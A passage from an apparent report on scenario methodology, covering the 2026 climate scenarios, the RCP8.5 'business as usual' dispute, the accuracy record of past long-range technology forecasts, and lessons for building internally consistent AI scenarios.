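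The integrated assessment models assume throughout that climate change does no damage, even to harvests or economic growth, so the scenarios fail a strict test of internal consistency by design. Van Vuuren and colleagues leave damage out because other researchers use the scenarios to estimate it and would otherwise count it twice, and because the models cover too few kinds of damage to estimate it properly. They accept that the scenarios are plausible only on this assumption, and that it matters most for High, where the damage would be greatest.

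### The seven scenarios of 2026

The estimates in the table are Hausfather's. "Overshoot" means that warming passes a target and later comes back down to it.

| Scenario | What happens to emissions | Net CO2, 2024–2100 (billion tonnes) | Warming in 2100, with 5–95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | As high as plausible, with climate policies rolled back | 3,820 | 3.3°C (2.6–4.4) |
| High-to-Low | High until mid-century, then down to net zero by 2100 | 2,566 | 2.8°C (2.1–4.0) |
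| Medium | Policies stay as they were in 2025 | 2,814 | 2.9°C (2.2–3.9) |
| Medium-to-Low | Medium until 2040, then down to net zero by 2100 | 1,757 | 2.3°C (1.7–3.3) |
| Low | Warming likely to stay below 2°C | 673 | 1.8°C (1.3–2.7) |
| Low-to-Negative | Return to 1.5°C after a larger overshoot | 384 | 1.7°C (1.2–2.5) |
| Very Low | Return to 1.5°C with as little overshoot as plausible | 310 | 1.6°C (1.1–2.5) |

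The set no longer has a baseline without climate policy, because many governments now have such policies and a world without them is no longer a natural point of comparison. The Medium scenario partly replaces the old baseline by showing what follows if governments do no more than they were doing in 2025. Van Vuuren and colleagues stress that Medium is not the "most likely" scenario, and they give no probabilities for any of the seven.

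The range has also narrowed at both ends. The lowest scenarios in the previous set had emissions falling fast from 2020. They did not, so some overshoot of 1.5°C now seems unavoidable. The new low scenarios depend on removing large amounts of CO2 from the air. Low-to-Negative stores about 1,750 billion tonnes underground by 2150, according to Hausfather, while one recent estimate of the prudent limit is 1,460 billion. Schmidt says people seem less bothered by implausible assumptions at the bottom of the range than at the top.

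### What emissions did

Pedersen and colleagues compared all the sets up to the SSPs with actual emissions after 1990. They grouped the scenarios into families with similar stories, such as "rapid growth" and "middle of the road", and compared yearly growth rates because the sets start from slightly different levels. Between 1990 and 2018, emissions from fossil fuels and industry grew by 1.7% a year on average, close to the medium scenarios in each set. The 1990 set performed worst. It had no high-emission scenario, and actual emissions rose above its whole range after 2000.

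The average conceals three very different periods, and each had its own critics.

| Period | Growth in CO2 emissions per year | Criticism during or soon after the period |
|---|---|---|
| 1992–1998 | 0.6% | The scenarios are too high (1998, 2003) |
| 1999–2012 | 2.6% | The scenarios are too low (2007, 2009, 2013) |
| 2013–2018 | 0.8% | The highest scenario is far too high (2017, 2020) |

The first two criticisms were based on mistaking a temporary change in emissions growth for a lasting one. The last of the "too low" papers appeared in 2013, after the boom that prompted it had ended. Pedersen and colleagues conclude that a few years of data are a poor guide to a century-long trend. The third criticism has a firmer basis because it also concerned how much coal there is to burn.

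This is a respectable record, but it's weaker evidence of foresight than it looks. When a set of scenarios covers a wide range, actual emissions have a good chance of falling within it. Scenarios also stay close together in their first decades, so the differences that matter most, in the second half of the century, remain untested. Two of the seven authors, Detlef van Vuuren and Rob Swart, had also helped build some of the scenarios they were assessing.

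The scenario sets were also less accurate for individual regions than for the world as a whole. The 1992 and 2000 sets underestimated the growth of emissions outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Inside the OECD, actual emissions followed the bottom of the 1992 range and fell below the later ranges. These errors partly cancelled out in the global total. Some of the mismatch comes from rich countries moving their industry abroad. When the OECD's emissions are calculated from everything its people consume, wherever it was made, they closely track the medium-high and high scenarios.

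Energy shows the same pattern. In the 1992 scenarios, non-fossil energy grew by between 2.8% and 4.9% a year, but it actually grew by 1.7% a year up to 2017. Nuclear power in particular fell short of most scenarios. Fossil energy also grew by 1.7% a year, so its share of the total stayed at about 82%. IS92a, the middle scenario, would have worked well for a climate modeller who needed only total global emissions. The same set of scenarios would have been much less useful to a company choosing between a reactor and a coal plant, or to an official planning for Asia's growth.

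### How an extreme case became "business as usual"

RCP8.5 was the highest of the four concentration pathways. In the decade before its publication, global CO2 emissions had risen by 30% and coal use by nearly 50%. In the scenario, both kept rising until 2100. Coal use grew fivefold, the population reached 12 billion, and vehicles ran on fuel made from coal once oil ran short. Its developers placed it at about the 90th percentile of the baseline scenarios then in the literature, so about nine in ten had lower emissions.

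The percentile describes only the scenarios that modellers chose to publish, so it doesn't imply a 10% chance that emissions would be at least that high if nobody acted. Modellers may publish an extreme case because it is interesting, or ten similar cases from the same model. *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble* compares the later SSP5-8.5 with projections that have probabilities attached. In those projections, the chance that emissions in 2100 will exceed the scenario's is well below 1%.

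Many researchers nevertheless treated RCP8.5 as the expected result of doing nothing. In *On the death of RCP8.5*, Hausfather, Peters and Forster attribute this partly to poor communication between the energy modellers who made the scenarios and the climate scientists who used them. The design of the set probably contributed too, because readers could easily assume that the three lower pathways represented different levels of climate policy and that only RCP8.5 had none. *A framework for experimental scenarios of global change in marine systems*, on coral reef research, describes the four pathways this way and calls RCP8.5 "business-as-usual". In fact, some baselines without climate policy had total emissions as low as those of RCP4.5. Actual emissions roughly followed RCP8.5 until the early 2010s, which added to the confusion.

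The mistake of treating RCP8.5 as business as usual matters most when someone uses the scenario to measure what a policy achieves. *Analyzing climate change impacts on health, energy, water resources, and biodiversity sectors*, a policy study for South Korea, takes RCP8.5 as business as usual, with 4.8°C of warming, and compares it with RCP4.5, at 2.8°C, a difference of 2°C. Hausfather and colleagues put the average of the published baselines at about 3.5°C. From that baseline, RCP4.5 prevents only about 0.7°C of warming, so using RCP8.5 nearly triples the apparent benefit.

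Correcting the error took years. Two researchers argued in 2017 that the scenario's expansion of coal was "exceptionally unlikely", and a 2020 comment in *Nature* called on scientists to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome. In *How Climate Scenarios Lost Touch With Reality*, Pielke and Ritchie (2021) called the episode a failure of self-correction in science. In 2022 the IPCC wrote that high-end scenarios had become "considerably less likely" but that nobody could rule them out, a passage quoted in AEI's *the battle for climate science and policy past and why it matters*. In April 2026, Van Vuuren and colleagues called the emission levels of SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5, "implausible", citing cheaper renewable energy, new climate policies and recent emissions. The following month President Trump said that the UN's "TOP Climate Committee" had admitted its projections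 were wrong, but the IPCC had published no such admission.

Schmidt gives two good examples of proper uses for extreme scenarios. Models of the Greenland ice sheet underestimate how fast it melts. Even under RCP8.5, none of them matched the melting already observed, so an exaggerated input may give a more realistic result. And when the IPCC wanted to describe a world at 4°C, it needed enough model runs that got that hot, which in practice meant SSP5-8.5. Both uses are valid even if the scenarios' assumptions about coal are unrealistic. Schmidt is much more critical of banks and consultants who treated the scenarios as predictions, and of a system that seems to take a decade to update them. He thinks annual updates would be possible if funders made them a priority.

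### Why two measures gave opposite verdicts

Schwalm and colleagues found in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions* (2020) that total CO2 emissions since 2005 under RCP8.5 were within 1% of the actual total. They also judged RCP8.5 the best match up to the middle of the century under current and stated policies, though other researchers were calling the scenario misleading that same year. Growth in actual emissions had slowed sharply after 2012, however, and over the past decade emissions have followed RCP4.5 more closely.

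Both findings can be right. Suppose a scenario and the world each emit 100 units in 2005. The scenario's emissions grow by 2% a year (an invented figure), while the world's grow at roughly the actual rates, 2.6% a year until 2012 and 0.8% after that. Their total emissions from 2005 to 2020 differ by only 0.3%, because the world emits more than the scenario in the early years and less in the later ones. But by 2020 the world's annual emissions are 5% lower than the scenario's and growing less than half as fast. If both continue at their latest rates, the scenario's emissions will be 50% higher than the world's by 2050.

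Schwalm and colleagues had a good reason for choosing total emissions, since warming depends mainly on how much CO2 has built up. The total is the right measure of how much warming past emissions have committed us to. But it is a poor guide to where emissions are heading, and it differs little between scenarios over so short a period. The actual total from 2005 to 2020 was also close to that of IS92a, which is not an extreme scenario.

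Pielke and colleagues (2022) instead proposed counting a scenario as plausible if its growth rates agree with observed emissions and with the International Energy Agency's near-term projections. Anyone can apply this test and get the same answer, but it relies heavily on recent growth, as the critics of 2003 and 2007 did when they went wrong. During the boom, the test might well have passed RCP8.5 and rejected some of the scenarios that proved more accurate.

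### Did the world escape RCP8.5?

Hausfather ran the highest scenarios of the three previous generations through one simple climate model and got between 4.6°C and 4.9°C of warming by 2100, with SSP5-8.5 at about 4.7°C. The new High scenario reaches 3.3°C, with about half the future CO2 emissions of SSP5-8.5. Every new scenario also stays below the old second-highest, SSP3-7.0, up to 2100. Pielke (2026), in *The Retreat Continues*, says that SSP3-7.0 is also declared implausible in the new set, though Van Vuuren and colleagues describe only SSP5-8.5 that way.

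Pielke argues that the top of the range fell because the old top was wrong, not because the world changed. He compares people who say the world had a narrow escape to a father who sees his son grow a foot in four years, calculates that the boy will be nine feet tall at 28, and takes him to a doctor. The doctor recommends good food and rest, and the son stops growing at six foot two. The advice may have been good, but the son was never going to be nine feet tall. Pielke argues that a scenario's plausibility should be judged by what people knew when they made it, and that RCP8.5 failed by that standard in 2011. It required about five times the world's proven coal reserves, and it required solar power, after decades of falling costs, to stop getting cheaper at its usual pace so that coal could take its place.

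Hausfather and colleagues concede much of this. They agree that RCP8.5 was never likely and that a tripling of emissions may not have been very plausible even in 2011. But they think a doubling was possible and that the world has moved away from it. To estimate how far, they replaced RCP8.5 with the average of the baseline scenarios in the IPCC's database, which gives about 3.5°C of warming in 2100. The provisional figure for the Medium scenario, with current policies, was 2.8°C, so they estimate real progress at 0.7°C. The full gap between the old worst case and Medium is about 1.7°C, so by their estimate about 1°C of it does not reflect progress.

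The estimate is rough, as its authors say, because nobody can observe what would have happened without these changes. The same subtraction with the final figure for Medium, 2.9°C, gives 0.6°C. A more serious problem is that an average of published scenarios doesn't measure likelihood, and neither does a percentile of them. But two outside estimates make the starting point more credible. Before the 2015 Paris climate agreement, the International Energy Agency put baseline warming at 3.5°C and the research group Climate Action Tracker put it at 3.6°C.

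The remaining dispute is mostly over who deserves credit for cheap solar power. Pielke treats its falling cost as a fifty-year trend that the modellers should have continued. Hausfather and colleagues reply that governments produced much of the trend, through American research funding, German and Japanese subsidies and, later, enormous Chinese investment. Both could be right, since a modeller in 2011 could have extended the trend without knowing whether the subsidies would last, and the trend might have slowed without them.

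Hindsight also makes RCP8.5 look less reasonable than it did at the time. Skeptical Science, a website that defends mainstream climate research, points out that around 2010 many people expected about 4°C of warming under current policies. It also cites a 2008 paper, led by Pielke, that called the baselines' assumptions about spontaneous progress away from carbon "optimistic at best". Pielke, one of the best-known critics of scenarios that were too high, had thus earlier criticised scenarios for being too hopeful. The argument about coal is harder to dismiss as hindsight, because estimates of reserves were available in 2011. Pielke therefore seems to be right about the old worst case, while Hausfather and colleagues have the better evidence on how the middle of the range moved.

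The coal problem partly remains, because even the new High scenario assumes the world will burn considerably more fossil fuel than the known reserves that companies can extract at today's prices. Van Vuuren and colleagues defend it by arguing that total resources, which include undiscovered and currently unprofitable deposits, are larger still. Pielke expects some researchers to use High as a baseline despite a clear statement in the design paper that it isn't one.

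### What carries over to AI, and what does not

The easiest lesson to apply to AI is that readers will probably take the most extreme scenario for the default if it is also the only one without new regulation. A government could then credit a safety law with preventing a catastrophe that was unlikely anyway, or a critic could dismiss every warning when the extreme case doesn't happen. Scenario authors can reduce this risk by including a separate reference scenario that assumes today's policies and by stating what the extreme one is for. The climate record suggests that a statement alone won't be enough, since RCP8.5 was taken for the likely outcome even though its developers never presented it that way.

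People could also disagree over which measure to use when judging AI scenarios. A scenario might correctly predict the total computing power used for training by 2028 but get its growth rate wrong, so supporters could cite the total and critics the growth rate. It might also predict the right year for a milestone only because two errors cancelled out, with chips arriving later than expected and better methods arriving earlier. Finding such errors requires checking the parts of a scenario as well as its headline result.

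But climate researchers have a form of accounting that AI researchers lack. Burning a tonne of a given kind of coal releases about the same amount of CO2 anywhere in the world, and the CO2 adds up in the air. For AI, one could write something like Kaya's identity by multiplying money spent, computation per dollar and capability per unit of computation. The first two factors can be counted, but the third depends on which capability one measures, and it changes whenever someone finds a better training method. No identity links capability to lost jobs or accidents, which most readers of AI scenarios want to know about.

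AI researchers also have no equivalent of CMIP, in which dozens of centres run the same inputs through different models, showing how much a result depends on the model. When two people get different answers from Epoch AI's GATE model, the difference only reflects their assumptions. Measurements of AI time horizons cover only a few years, whereas records of fossil CO2 emissions go back to 1751. Pedersen and colleagues had almost three decades of data, which was long enough to see periods of fast and slow growth balance out. A scenario that ends in 2030 is too short for that, so a single two-year boom or slump could determine whether it looks right or wrong.

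Two habits of climate modellers would do harm if AI researchers copied them. The first is leaving out the damage that warming does to the economy. Emissions figures can still be useful without it, but an AI scenario that left out the comparable feedback, AI systems speeding up AI research, would omit the main thing people disagree about. The second is updating scenarios slowly. The set replaced by the 2026 scenarios used historical data only up to 2015. AI scenarios with the same cut-off would rely on data from before the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

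## How accurate were earlier long-range technology forecasts and scenarios?

Published assessments of technology forecasts made more than ten years ahead put their success rate anywhere from 14% to 76%, largely because the assessors counted success differently. Most technology forecasts concern events, such as a landing on Mars or the automation of office work, so assessors must judge whether and when each event happened, whereas climate researchers can compare an emissions scenario with a measured total. Several assessments found that forecasts about computing did better than forecasts about most other subjects.

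### RAND's Delphi study of 1964

In the Delphi method, experts answer a questionnaire individually, without meeting as a group. The organisers then send everyone a summary of the answers and some of the reasons for them, and ask again. This lets the experts learn from one another without a persuasive speaker or a famous name swaying the rest.

Gordon and Helmer (1964), in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, used Delphi to look up to fifty years ahead. They approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire, half of them RAND staff or consultants. Six panels covered scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. Each panel received four questionnaires, about two months apart. The science panel worked like this:

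1. Panellists listed inventions that the world urgently needed and that seemed feasible within 50 years. The organisers reduced the answers to 49 items.
2. Each panellist gave the probability that an item would arrive in each of several periods. From these the organisers worked out the year by which that person thought the chance had reached 50%, and then took the median across the panel.
3. The organisers announced where the panel broadly agreed and asked dissenters for their reasons.
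4. They sent out the minority's reasons alongside the majority's view and asked for new dates.

One item was correcting some hereditary defects by altering genes. Over the rounds, the median answer moved from 1993 to 2000, and the middle half of the answers narrowed from 1982–2033 to 1990–2010. This was a good forecast, since doctors began the first approved trial of gene therapy for an inherited disease in 1990 and had their first clear successes around 2000.

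When questions were repeated, the spread of answers typically shrank to five eighths of its original size. Some of this agreement came from changes to the questions. The organisers first asked the automation panel when computers would become the most significant intelligence on Earth, and at least a quarter of the panel answered "never". They then asked about a machine that understands standard IQ tests and scores above 150, and the median answer was 1995. In the last round they explained that "understands" only meant answering questions printed in English, and the median moved to 1990. The panel had agreed on a date for a much narrower achievement than the first question described. Even so, no machine could read and answer such a test until language models did about thirty years after that date.

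The automation panel also expected computers to displace a quarter of the workforce from offices and services in the 1970s. Almost all the panelists considered the resulting unemployment a very serious problem, and a third expected social upheaval. Most of the others thought countermeasures would prevent the worst, and rated new kinds of jobs and retraining the most promising. Gordon and Helmer wondered whether earning a living would become a privilege. Several of the technologies on the panel's list arrived, including direct links between shops and banks to check a customer's credit, but American unemployment in 2000 was about 4%.

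Gordon and Helmer used the panels' answers to describe the world in 1984 and 2000. They described a 1984 with a permanent base on the Moon, automatic translation and widespread use of drugs to change people's personalities. By 2000, in their description, people would have landed on Mars, and ocean farms would help feed a population of 5.1 billion. The descriptions were right about communication satellites and organ transplants but wrong about the Moon and Mars, and they underestimated the population in 2000, which was about 6.1 billion.

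Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, checked 61 of the study's forecasts and found that about one in six was correct. A forecast counted as correct if its date was off by no more than 30% of the forecast's length. For example, the IQ machine was predicted in 1964 to arrive 26 years later, in 1990, so arrival in any year from 1982 to 1998 would have counted.

This is a poor result, but the median dates leave out how widely the panelists' answers varied. For an event with a median date of 2000, the middle half of the answers typically ran from 1988 to 2024. Gordon and Helmer also wrote that they were mapping possible futures rather than predicting a single one, and that their method could not uncover unexpected breakthroughs.

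### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

Herman Kahn brought the word "scenario" into strategy at RAND, then left to co-found the Hudson Institute in 1961. *The Year 2000* (1967), which he wrote with Anthony Wiener, became the best-known work of professional futurism. It lists a hundred technical innovations that they considered "very likely" before the end of the century.

Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight people with experience in science and industry grade Kahn and Wiener's list of a hundred innovations. As Muehlhauser (2016) describes in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, each judge graded each innovation on a five-point scale: "Bingo", "Okay", "Not Yet", "Oops", and "What?", the last for forecasts that made the judge wonder what Kahn and Wiener had been thinking. About 45 of the hundred received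 an average grade of "Okay" or better, which counted as accurate.

The best forecasts included cheap high-capacity communication, "pervasive business use of computers" and television broadcast directly from satellites to homes. The worst included human hibernation for months or years, nuclear explosives for digging and mining, and a cheap defence against ballistic missiles. About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communication were correct, compared with at most about 50% in any other field.

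Albright's explanation is that by 1967 computers and communication equipment had been getting visibly better and cheaper for years. Falling costs also let more people experiment, and their work kept the trend going. Hibernation had no such trend behind it. This explanation is sensible, but the wording of the forecasts may have helped too. "Pervasive business use of computers" can come true in many more ways than hibernation for months, which is a specific feat.

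Kahn and Wiener were badly overconfident if they expected most of the list to come true. They wrote that a responsible person could call each innovation very likely and that they would probably agree in 90–95% of cases. Muehlhauser considers a milder reading, in which they only meant that 90–95 of the innovations each had a good chance. He rejects it because of a second list in the book, of 25 "less likely" innovations. Kahn and Wiener put the odds on these at about even, give or take a factor of five, so the most likely could have had a probability of 5/6, or 83%. For the second list to be less likely than the first, each of the hundred innovations needed a probability above 83%. In that case at least 83 of them should have arrived. (Elsewhere in the book, Kahn and Wiener deny that they are trying to predict any particular aspect of the future.)

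### *The Limits to Growth* and the problem of the turning point

*The Limits to Growth* (1972), written by a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for the Club of Rome, presents a set of scenarios calculated with a single model, World3. The model tracks population, industry, food, natural resources and pollution, and calculates how they affect one another over time. In the "standard run", population and industry grow until the easily reached resources are gone. A rising share of investment then goes into extracting what is left, and factories wear out faster than the economy can replace them. Industrial output falls, followed by food production and population. In other runs with different assumptions, pollution ends growth when resources are doubled, and early limits on population and industry prevent the decline.

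Mullins found only three statements in the book that could be graded like the Delphi forecasts, and two of them passed. Three statements are far too few to judge a book whose main results are curves, so other researchers have compared the curves with data.

Graham Turner's *A comparison of The Limits to Growth with thirty years of reality* (2008) compared three of the book's scenarios with data for 1970 to 2000. The standard run fitted best, ahead of a scenario with rapid technical progress and one in which society stabilises itself. Gaya Herrington's *Update to limits to growth* (2021) compared four scenarios with newer data. The two best matches were the scenario with doubled resources, which ends in collapse, and the one with rapid technical progress, which ends in a milder decline. The standard run was no longer among the top two. Nebel and colleagues' *Recalibration of limits to growth*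 (2023) adjusted the model's parameters to fit the historical data better. The adjusted model still produces a collapse, but most of the peaks are higher and come a few years later.

These comparisons offer little evidence that a collapse is coming, although people often cite them for that purpose. In an invented example, the world uses one unit of a resource in 1970 and its use grows by 3% a year. The resource runs out in 2027 if there are 150 units in the ground, and in 2047 if there are 300. Use up to 2020 is the same in both cases, and also the same if the resource never runs out, so fifty years of perfectly matching data would give no reason to prefer one case to another.

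The comparisons can provide evidence against scenarios that should already have diverged from the others. Turner's results were some evidence against the stabilised world, and Herrington also found that it fitted worst, though the differences were often still small. But according to Herrington, the four scenarios diverge strongly only after 2020. The recalibration doesn't solve this problem, because it fits the model to a period of growth, while the collapse comes from how the model's equations connect industry, resources and pollution. Those connections have not yet been tested against data.

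Checking the variables that should change first would be more informative. In the standard run, the share of investment going into resource extraction rises before output falls, so it could distinguish the scenarios earlier than output does. AI scenarios also need early indicators, because a scenario in which AI progress accelerates sharply in 2030 and one in which it stalls that year may fit the data equally well in 2029, and supporters of both could claim to be on track.

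### Larger samples

Several researchers have graded forecasts in bulk, because a single famous book may be unusually good or bad. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested nine attributes of forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon clearly affected accuracy. Quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones. However, a larger share of the events that experts predicted eventually happened than with any other method, so experts seem better at predicting whether something will happen, and quantitative methods better at predicting when. Forecasts about computers and about autonomous or robotic technologies were more accurate than the rest, but the researchers could not explain why from their data.

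In that study, about 38% of forecasts looking up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of longer-range forecasts did. Kott and Perconti (2018) report these figures in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, but found their own results more encouraging. They took 81 forecasts for 2020 from five works of the 1990s, including a war novel by a US Army intelligence officer. Ten senior army scientists graded the forecasts, mostly as true or false but with partial credit where it seemed fair. The average score was 0.76.

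A central finding was that forecasts were more accurate for information technologies than for physical ones. Forecasts about sensors, command systems, and cyber and electronic warfare had an average accuracy score of 0.87, compared with 0.65 for those about weapons, vehicles and protection. Forecasts about weapons that need a direct view of the target, including lasers and electromagnetic guns, scored lowest, at 0.50.

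Mullins's study is the broadest of the three. Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker, commissioned it to find out how far it could rely on long-range forecasts. Mullins extracted forecasts from 16 documents and could check 435 of them, on subjects from population to space travel. All had horizons of at least ten years, and 35% succeeded.

| Forecasts | Assessment | What counted as success | Result |
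|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's Delphi study, 1964 | Mullins | Event within 30% of the forecast's length, early or late | About 16% of 61 |
| Kahn and Wiener's list, 1967 | Albright | Average grade of "Okay" or better | About 45% of 100 |
| Technology, 11 or more years ahead | Fye and colleagues | Event within 30%, as above | 14% |
| 16 documents, 10 or more years ahead | Mullins | Event within 30%, as above | 35% of 435 |
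| Military technology for 2020 | Kott and Perconti | Demonstrated, on sale or in trial use anywhere by 2020 | Average score of 0.76 |

The military forecasts faced the easiest test. A system counted as soon as one country had built and demonstrated it, even if no army had adopted it, and a forecast wasn't penalized if the system arrived twenty years early. Kott and Perconti had good reasons to ignore adoption, since armies may not buy a weapon until they need it. But a test of whether a technology exists is little help in judging how widely people will use it. They also removed the forecasters' caveats, changing "it is possible that" to "will", which probably made some of the forecasts look worse than they were. They finished the grading in 2018, two years before the forecasts fell due.

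The error allowed by the 30% rule grows with the length of the forecast, from 18 months for a forecast made five years ahead to nine years for one made thirty years ahead. In Mullins's sample, the success rate did not fall with distance. It was 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years, and 36% beyond that. Longer forecasts could still have had much larger errors in years, so these rates don't show that the distant future is as easy to predict as the near future.

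Mullins also ranked the methods. Forecasts from quantitative trends succeeded 48% of the time, those from models 38%, those from games and scenarios 30%, and those from experts 16%. This ranking is weak evidence against scenarios, because all but one of the expert forecasts came from Gordon and Helmer, and more than half of the scenario forecasts came from a single study for the OECD. It mostly compares a few documents that also differed in subject and date. A success rate is also an unfair measure of a set of contrasting scenarios, because they cannot all come true. The National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) points out that a forecast can be useful without being accurate.

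### Why the record teaches so little

After commissioning Mullins's study and looking for others, Muehlhauser concluded in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) that little can be learned from past exercises about whether long-range forecasting works. One reason is that many forecasts are too vague to grade. The RAND panels expected "a central data storage facility with wide access" between 1971 and 1991, and whether they were right depends on whether "wide" means thousands of people or billions. They also expected "high-IQ machines" by 2000, and a generous grader might count the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997. Mullins had a different problem with a forecast that soldiers would have a light rocket weapon by 1984, because the bazooka had already existed since 1942.

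Even a precise forecast may be hard to check if nobody published matching figures. One forecast concerned the number of Americans aged 14 and over, but one of the two available sources counted only those aged 15 and over. Mullins could not verify 43% of the forecasts that seemed gradeable at first, and these may well differ from the rest.

Most forecasters also gave no probabilities, so we can't tell whether someone who was right half the time was overconfident, having been 90% sure of each forecast, or well calibrated, having been 50% sure. No one recorded what an ordinary educated person or a straight-line extrapolation of the past trend would have predicted at the time. Without such a comparison, a high score may only mean that the forecasts were easy. Muehlhauser adds that forecasters had little reason to try to be accurate when nobody planned to check, that the studies rarely show what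 caused a good result, and that old exercises may differ too much from the forecasts people want to make now.

Another problem is which forecasts survive and get graded. *Taking apart the roads ahead*, on the history of forecasts about information technology, observes that people tend to forget failed forecasts. Assessors also tend to grade famous books, such as *The Year 2000*. Kott and Perconti's systematic search helps, but it could only find works that had been published and kept, and they excluded those with too little technical detail.

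The graders know how things turned out. Someone who uses the internet every day will easily see it in a vague sentence from 1964, where a reader in 1980 might have seen a large library computer. Using several independent graders reduces the effect of individual quirks, but they all share this hindsight. It would be better to settle what a forecast means before anyone knows the outcome.

### The kinds of error, and which to expect with AI

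A single success rate doesn't distinguish a forecast that was off by three years from an absurd one. Scenario writers will find it more useful to know how the forecasts failed.

Fye and colleagues and Mullins both found that forecasters were about as likely to expect events too early as too late, so adding ten years to every predicted date would not fix the problem. Machine intelligence looks like an exception in the 1964 study, whose panels expected good automatic translation and the IQ machine decades too early. This doesn't establish a rule, especially since Fye and colleagues found forecasts about autonomous technologies relatively accurate. But the two examples do show that the good record of computing forecasts doesn't automatically extend to AI. In the 1960s people could measure the falling cost of computation, but they had no measurement linking that to when a machine would understand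 English.

Forecasts of AI are very likely to get dates wrong for the same reason. Researchers can project spending on chips, the price of computation and, more recently, time horizons (the length of tasks AI can complete). But most of the dates readers care about are for later developments, such as AI taking over AI research, and forecasters have to guess how much of the measured quantity those developments require. A scenario can therefore be right about computing power in 2030 but wrong by a decade about when AI will be able to do what it describes.

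Forecasters have also picked the wrong technology for a real need. The 1964 automation panel expected home machines to print newspapers sent from a distance. People now get news at home electronically, but they read it on a screen. Such errors are often harmless. A government that prepared for automated research is still prepared if it comes from a different training method than the scenario expected. The error matters more when a safety plan depends on the method, for example by relying on people being able to read a model's reasoning in plain language.

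A related risk is assuming that everything will advance as fast as software. Results from Albright and from Kott and Perconti both suggest that physical technologies are harder to forecast. Some AI scenarios go from automated research to factories full of robots and new power stations within a few years, so their later chapters deserve less confidence than their earlier ones.

In other cases forecasters were right about the technology but wrong about its effect on society. The 1964 panel's fear of mass unemployment is the clearest example. Nathan Rosenberg, an economic historian, says in *Lack of imagination can stifle progress* that people who witnessed the birth of the telephone, the laser and the computer often misjudged their social and economic effects. This is probably the error most likely to recur with AI. A machine's abilities depend on engineering and often follow a measured trend,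 while its effects on society depend on how employers, customers, courts and voters respond, both to the machine and to the forecasts about it. For example, a forecast of mass unemployment may encourage retraining that prevents it. The panel's fear was wrong for the twentieth century, but this is only weak evidence about machines that can do far more kinds of work than those of the 1970s.

Forecasters also missed some developments entirely. The automation panel dated 25 developments, and none of them was a personal computer. Bill Gates had to rewrite *The Road Ahead*, his 1995 book about the future of computing, in 1996 because Microsoft had since reorganised its whole business around the internet. Kahn and Wiener's forecast of cheap worldwide communication covers the internet if read generously, but nobody could have predicted Microsoft's reorganisation from it.

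None of the assessments counts the important developments that forecasters failed to predict. Kott and Perconti call this perhaps the most serious limitation of their study and point out that a missed weapon can be as dangerous to a country as a false alarm. A list of forecasts could score 100% and still leave out the most important invention of the period. AI makes omissions more likely, since systems that do research may produce discoveries in fields that the scenario's author never considered. An author can still ask whether a plan would work if an important event occurred that appears in none of the scenarios.

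## How can a set of AI scenarios be made internally consistent?

A scenario is internally consistent if no part of it contradicts another. This test applies to each scenario separately, because the scenarios in a set are supposed to disagree with one another. AI scenarios are hard to make consistent because they usually combine engineering, company finances, diplomacy and the labour market, and an author who knows one of these subjects well can easily write something impossible about another.

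### Four kinds of inconsistency

- Logical contradiction: two statements can't both be true because of what they mean. An American company can't be two years ahead of every rival while a Chinese company is only six months behind it.
- Causal tension: two statements could both be true, but one tends to undo the other. Two governments might sign a binding treaty to limit AI while racing each other for superiority, but it is hard to see what would hold the treaty together.
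- Numerical mismatch: the quantities don't fit. A scenario's data centres need more electricity than its power stations produce, or more money than its investors have.
- Wrong order in time: something happens before its cause, or continues after the conditions for it have ended.

Clear definitions are enough to settle a logical contradiction, and arithmetic settles a numerical mismatch. Causal tension is a matter of degree, and people with different theories of politics will disagree about where it occurs.

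For its scenarios, the Centre for Future Generations estimates that the largest training run of 2024 used about 4.6 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. In its fastest scenario, this figure at first grows about 3.5-fold a year. If that rate held, the largest run would reach about 8 × 10²⁹ operations by 2030, eight times the upper limit that the Centre takes from Epoch AI's study of power, chips and data. The Centre therefore lowers the growth rate every year in all its scenarios.

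"The Plateau" still seems to contain one mismatch. Growth starts at 2.5-fold and the growth factor shrinks by 30% a year, so the largest training run of 2027 should be at most about a fifth larger than 2026's. But in the story, a company begins 2027 by launching a run five times larger than any public model's. The Centre doesn't list this run among its exceptions to the growth rates, so the two are consistent only if companies had already trained much bigger models in secret.

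Errors in the order of events are harder to spot because each event can look fine by itself. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) gives a simplified oil crisis as an example. A cartel has to be united to impose an embargo, and a united cartel can later split. Both events pass if the scenario's author checks only whether each was possible when it happened, but the story then contains an embargo that a divided cartel is still enforcing. The remedy is a rule that the cartel must be united throughout any embargo. An AI scenario might need a rule that whenever foreign inspectors are checking American data centres, the United States still belongs to the treaty that allows the inspections.

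Even a careful team can get the order of real events wrong. The Centre closed its scenarios to new material in April 2025 and describes two events as later ones that it could include only in its final reviews. These events, a release by the Chinese company DeepSeek and the AI Action Summit in Paris, took place in January and February 2025, before the cutoff.

### Listing every combination

Morphological analysis is the most common systematic method in AI scenario sets published by governments and think tanks. Analysts choose several factors and a few possible states for each. They list every combination of states, then remove any that contain incompatible states.

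The method is practical because the analysts can judge pairs of states instead of whole combinations. With 14 factors that have three or four states each, there can be 15 million combinations but only about a thousand pairs. Striking out one pair removes every combination that contains it. But the method can miss three states that are impossible together even though each pair is possible. New data centres, electric cars and a steel industry might need more electricity than a country has, even if it has enough for any two of them.

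The UK's Government Office for Science, known as GO-Science, used the method in 2023 for a set of scenarios about AI in 2030. GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) describes the steps:

1. Desk research and expert workshops produced 27 uncertainties, which the team grouped into five: capability, access, safety, use and global cooperation.
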